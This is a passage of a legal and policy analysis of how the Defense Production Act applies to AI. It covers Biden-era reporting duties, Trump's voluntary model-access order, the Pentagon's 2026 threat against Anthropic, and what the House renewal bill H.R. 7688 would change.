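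Some legal effects of the old requirement also remained. Section 706 of the Act allows prosecution for offenses committed before an order ended, so a company that had willfully ignored the January 2024 survey could in principle still have faced charges. The confidentiality rule still protected what companies had already submitted, because it covers all information obtained under section 705.

The repeal gave the critics the result they wanted but did not settle whether they were right about the law. A later president could issue a similar order and defend it with the same argument.

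### From required reports to voluntary access

On June 2, 2026, Trump took a different approach to the same problem with Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasized that participation was voluntary and that the order did not impose formal licensing.

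Trump's order asked developers for access to their models, which was more valuable than what Biden's had required because officials could test the models themselves. Under section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, officials would have received the companies' accounts of their own tests. But developers could refuse Trump's request, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major companies did so or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

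The two orders also selected models differently. Biden's interim test was the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can estimate in advance. Trump's order called for a classified process to measure a model's cyber capabilities. This measures danger more directly, but it requires a model to test, so it gives officials no warning of planned training runs. It could also miss a model whose main danger was biological.

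Some of the old objections apply to the new system too. The Congressional Research Service cautioned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, much as Mace had argued in 2024. The attorneys general had complained of a "governmental black box" under Biden. In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration would not disclose details of its own AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

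The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat on the Banking Committee, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that having "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system and national security at risk, FedScoop reported.

Besides relying on cooperation, the administration used export controls to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The Defense Production Act also remained available, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

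## How did AI figure in the effort to renew the Act in 2025 and 2026?

AI hardly came up in the renewal debate until February 2026, when the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Until then the Banking Committee had concentrated on minerals, medicines and weapons. The main House bill to renew the Act mentions AI only once and neither bans nor authorizes reports like the ones Biden required.

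### The Banking Committee's hearing

In April 2025, five months before the Act was due to expire, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Republican and Democrat, introduced S. 1452, a one-year extension. The committee discussed larger changes on May 22.

No senator or witness mentioned AI at the hearing, according to the transcript of the Senate Banking Committee's *Securing America*. Scott, who wanted the Act "tightly tailored" to its original purposes, talked about munitions, rare earths and antibiotics, and referred only in general terms to "advanced technologies" for the armed forces. Warren talked about where companies make computer chips, and said the American share of world production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%. An executive of Perpetua Resources, a mining company, said $59 million awarded under the Act had kept its Idaho antimony project going through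 years of permitting.

Mike Rounds, the committee member who had objected to Biden's use of the Act for AI, attended but did not raise the subject again. He asked about foreign purchases of farmland near military bases and about mineral processing.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, came closest to the old objection when he complained that the Biden White House had expanded the Act "beyond congressional intention", but his example was green energy. John McGinn of George Mason University, who had managed parts of the Act at the Pentagon, replied that politically charged uses tend to bring new restrictions. He said the $750 million cap on the Act's fund dated from an earlier renewal, after the government had paid for projects that some politicians opposed. Senators could have responded to Biden's reporting duty in the same way, by rewriting section 705, but nobody at the hearing suggested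 it.

Rush Doshi, a former White House official for China policy, argued against limiting the Act to military goods. He said Congress could instead update the definition of national defense, for example by listing the threats or scenarios that justify using the Act. Scott himself asked Doshi about the need to "define and perhaps expand" the definition, and mentioned cybersecurity and space. Expanding the definition is hard to reconcile with keeping the Act tightly tailored, and an expanded definition could easily have included AI.

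Doshi also said, without objection from any senator, that Title VII could help the government find Chinese "threat vectors in our networks". This would presumably mean asking private companies about their security, as Biden's order had done.

The emphasis on supply is understandable given the money involved. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 alone included about $30.4 billion, with the largest amounts for chemicals, minerals, and missiles and munitions. Section 705 costs little to use, and by May 2025 the government had stopped using it to demand regular reports from AI developers.

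### The lapse of 2025

S. 1452 did not become law before the Act expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived the Act in November through a stopgap spending law that extended it to January 30, 2026. A further extension runs to September 30, 2026.

The lapse ended the government's general authority to place new priority orders under Title I, but section 705 had a two-year extension, so officials could in principle still have sent AI developers a survey in October 2025.

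### The threat against Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop them. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

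Amodei answered that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Hegseth was threatening to use the authority to place priority orders under Title I, which would take away one developer's freedom to decide what to sell and to whom. Biden's order had relied on section 705 and left developers free to make those decisions.

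Title I probably does not reach that far. The government can clearly require a company to fill its order first, but it is less clear that it can change the company's terms of sale. Ordering Anthropic to retrain a model would go further still, because the Pentagon would be demanding something the company did not make. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that they were ordinary contract clauses, open to negotiation.

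Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, criticized the threat in a joint statement. At the 2025 hearing, both had called for vigorous use of the Act to bring drug manufacturing and mineral production back to the United States. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican on the Banking Committee, faulted the Pentagon for conducting the dispute in public.

Anthropic did not give in, and the Pentagon did not use the Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether Title I allows the government to override an AI developer's restrictions. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued over the designation in March.

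### What the House bill says about AI

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the bill revises most of the Act and would have taken much longer than a day to write.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0, probably on March 4. Some accounts give that date, while the Congressional Research Service gives April 15. The printed bill lists April 15 as the day the committee reported it to the House, a formal step that often comes weeks after a vote.

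AI appears in a passage that would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the interagency Defense Production Act Committee. The subcommittee would study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and how industry and government could use them to save resources and fill gaps in supply chains. It would choose which technologies to cover but would have to consider six fields, the first being "artificial intelligence and robotics".

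This passage treats AI mainly as a tool for the government to adopt. It does not call for the subcommittee to examine dangerous models, and it gives the subcommittee no power of its own to question developers.

The Act already deals with AI in one other place, a recent addition called Title VIII. It restricts some American investments in AI and other sensitive technologies in China and several other countries, and requires investors to notify the government of some other investments. The title does not cover what American developers do at home. H.R. 7688 would renumber the title without changing its substance.

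Several of the bill's general changes would matter more for AI than the new subcommittee:

| | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for demanding information | "necessary or appropriate", in the president's discretion | "necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Whatever the president obtains "in order to" perform them | Information "essential to" perform them |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | The government may not use section 705 to obtain it |
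| Maximum fine for defying an information demand or a Title I order | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market | Allowed if the material is scarce and essential, and defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption | Also requires a declared emergency or disaster, and normally ends after one year |
| Lawsuits over actions under the Act | No special court for most challenges | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

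### Would the bill have allowed Biden's reporting duty?

H.R. 7688 would probably have allowed most of it, though the government would have had a harder time defending some of the questions. The bill's emergency requirement applies to Title I but not to section 705, which would still cover "any person" and authorize industry studies.

A survey of the companies training large models, including their plans and hardware, would easily meet the stricter test, because the government cannot assess what the AI industry could do for national defense without knowing who is in it. Questions about how developers protect their model weights would probably meet it too, since a company that cannot prevent the theft of its product is a poor supplier for the military.

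Requiring companies to report red-team results would be harder to justify. Under current law the president can argue that such information is at least appropriate and that the Act leaves the judgment to him. H.R. 7688 would remove both arguments. Officials would have to show that they needed to know, for example, whether a model could copy itself. BIS's 2024 proposal would have let it ask about matters not on its list. That provision would be the most vulnerable, because it is hard to show that an unspecified question is necessary.

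But other parts of the bill would help the government. H.R. 7688 would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. Officials could use this to justify asking whether a model makes biological weapons easier to develop, one of the subjects in Biden's order that had little to do with military supply. If the new subcommittee chose to cover AI, the Act itself would require an analysis of AI's effects on national defense. Officials could then argue that they needed developers' answers to carry out the Act, a claim that was the weakest point in Biden's legal case.

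The limit on personal data would have made little difference, because the reports under Biden's order were mainly about models, machines and security. The bill defines sensitive information broadly, as anything whose disclosure could cause an individual "substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience, or unfairness". BIS would therefore have needed to keep some details out of the reports, such as private information that testers had extracted from a model, but it could still have collected the rest.

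The higher fine would not have made much difference either, but the change in courts could have mattered. A developer challenging the duty could not have picked a sympathetic district court in its home state, and a single appeals court would have settled the question unless the Supreme Court took the case.

The bill would also leave the existing gap in oversight of section 705. Agencies would have to report every year on how they had used their powers under Title I and what is now Title III, and the Banking Committee would hear testimony on the results. But the list of actions agencies must report does not include demands for information.

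### Would it have stopped Hegseth's threat?

The Congressional Research Service reads the new emergency requirement as a condition on Title I in general, though the requirement looks at first like a response to what happened in February. Under this reading, the president could use the title only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

The bill's wording is narrower than that, because it would insert the requirement into section 101(b), which restricts when Title I can be used "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order requiring one company to serve the Pentagon does not control general distribution. The power to put a particular order first comes from section 101(a), where the bill's main change is to delete the words "or appropriate". Read literally, the bill would have let Hegseth send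 Anthropic a priority order without any declared emergency.

Even on the broader reading, the protection would be modest, because a president can declare a national emergency just by signing a declaration. The government would still have to use the power to address that emergency, and a court could examine whether it did.

Deleting "or appropriate" would help a company in Anthropic's position somewhat more. Without those words, the Pentagon would have had to argue that an unrestricted version of Claude was necessary for national defense. That would have been difficult because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

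Another provision could have worked against Anthropic. H.R. 7688 would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Its definition of these technologies comes from the rules on foreign takeovers, which rely heavily on export-control lists. If a model fell within that definition, the president could perhaps waive the regulation that lets a seller insist on its regular terms. The wording does not limit the waiver to procurement delays, though those may be what the bill's sponsors had in mind.

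The emergency requirement would restrict a different use of Title I more, the partial licensing system that Bullock and colleagues described in 2024. Section 101(b) would apply if a president tried to control who could buy advanced AI chips throughout the civilian market. The government would need a declared emergency, and the controls would end after a year unless the president reported to Congress that an extension of up to 180 days was essential.

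### No Senate bill, and another deadline

As of August 13, 2026, no senator had introduced a companion bill to H.R. 7688, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scott and Warren had agreed in 2025 that the Act needed renewing, but the Banking Committee had not produced a comparable rewrite.

In 2025, the Armed Services Committee proposed separate industrial powers for the Pentagon. These would have made the military less dependent on the Defense Production Act, which the Banking Committee oversees. In June 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate defense panel wanted to limit the Pentagon's direct investments, create an oversight board and require briefings. H.R. 7688 would keep the government's stake below 15% in similar investments made under the Act and send the details to the two banking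 committees. The defense bill has an advantage because Congress passes one every year.

The administration kept using the Act while Congress put off the larger decisions. Roll Call reported that the Energy Department had set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. Democrats could criticize this coal funding as a political use of the Act, as Moreno had criticized Biden's green-energy projects.

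Congress extended the Act once more in a stopgap spending law. The August draft moved the Act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and changed none of its powers, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House cleared the final version 370 to 48, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026). Trump signed it on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

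By the end of November Congress had not passed another extension. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), Rounds, who also sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he expected a stopgap "until sometime in February or March". The White House had reportedly suggested March 31. A new stopgap would renew the Act only if Congress included it among the laws to be extended, as it did in August. H.R. 7688 will die when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

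If the Act lapsed on December 11, the Pentagon would lose the power that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, at least for new orders. The power Biden used to impose the reporting requirement in his AI order would last until December 2028.
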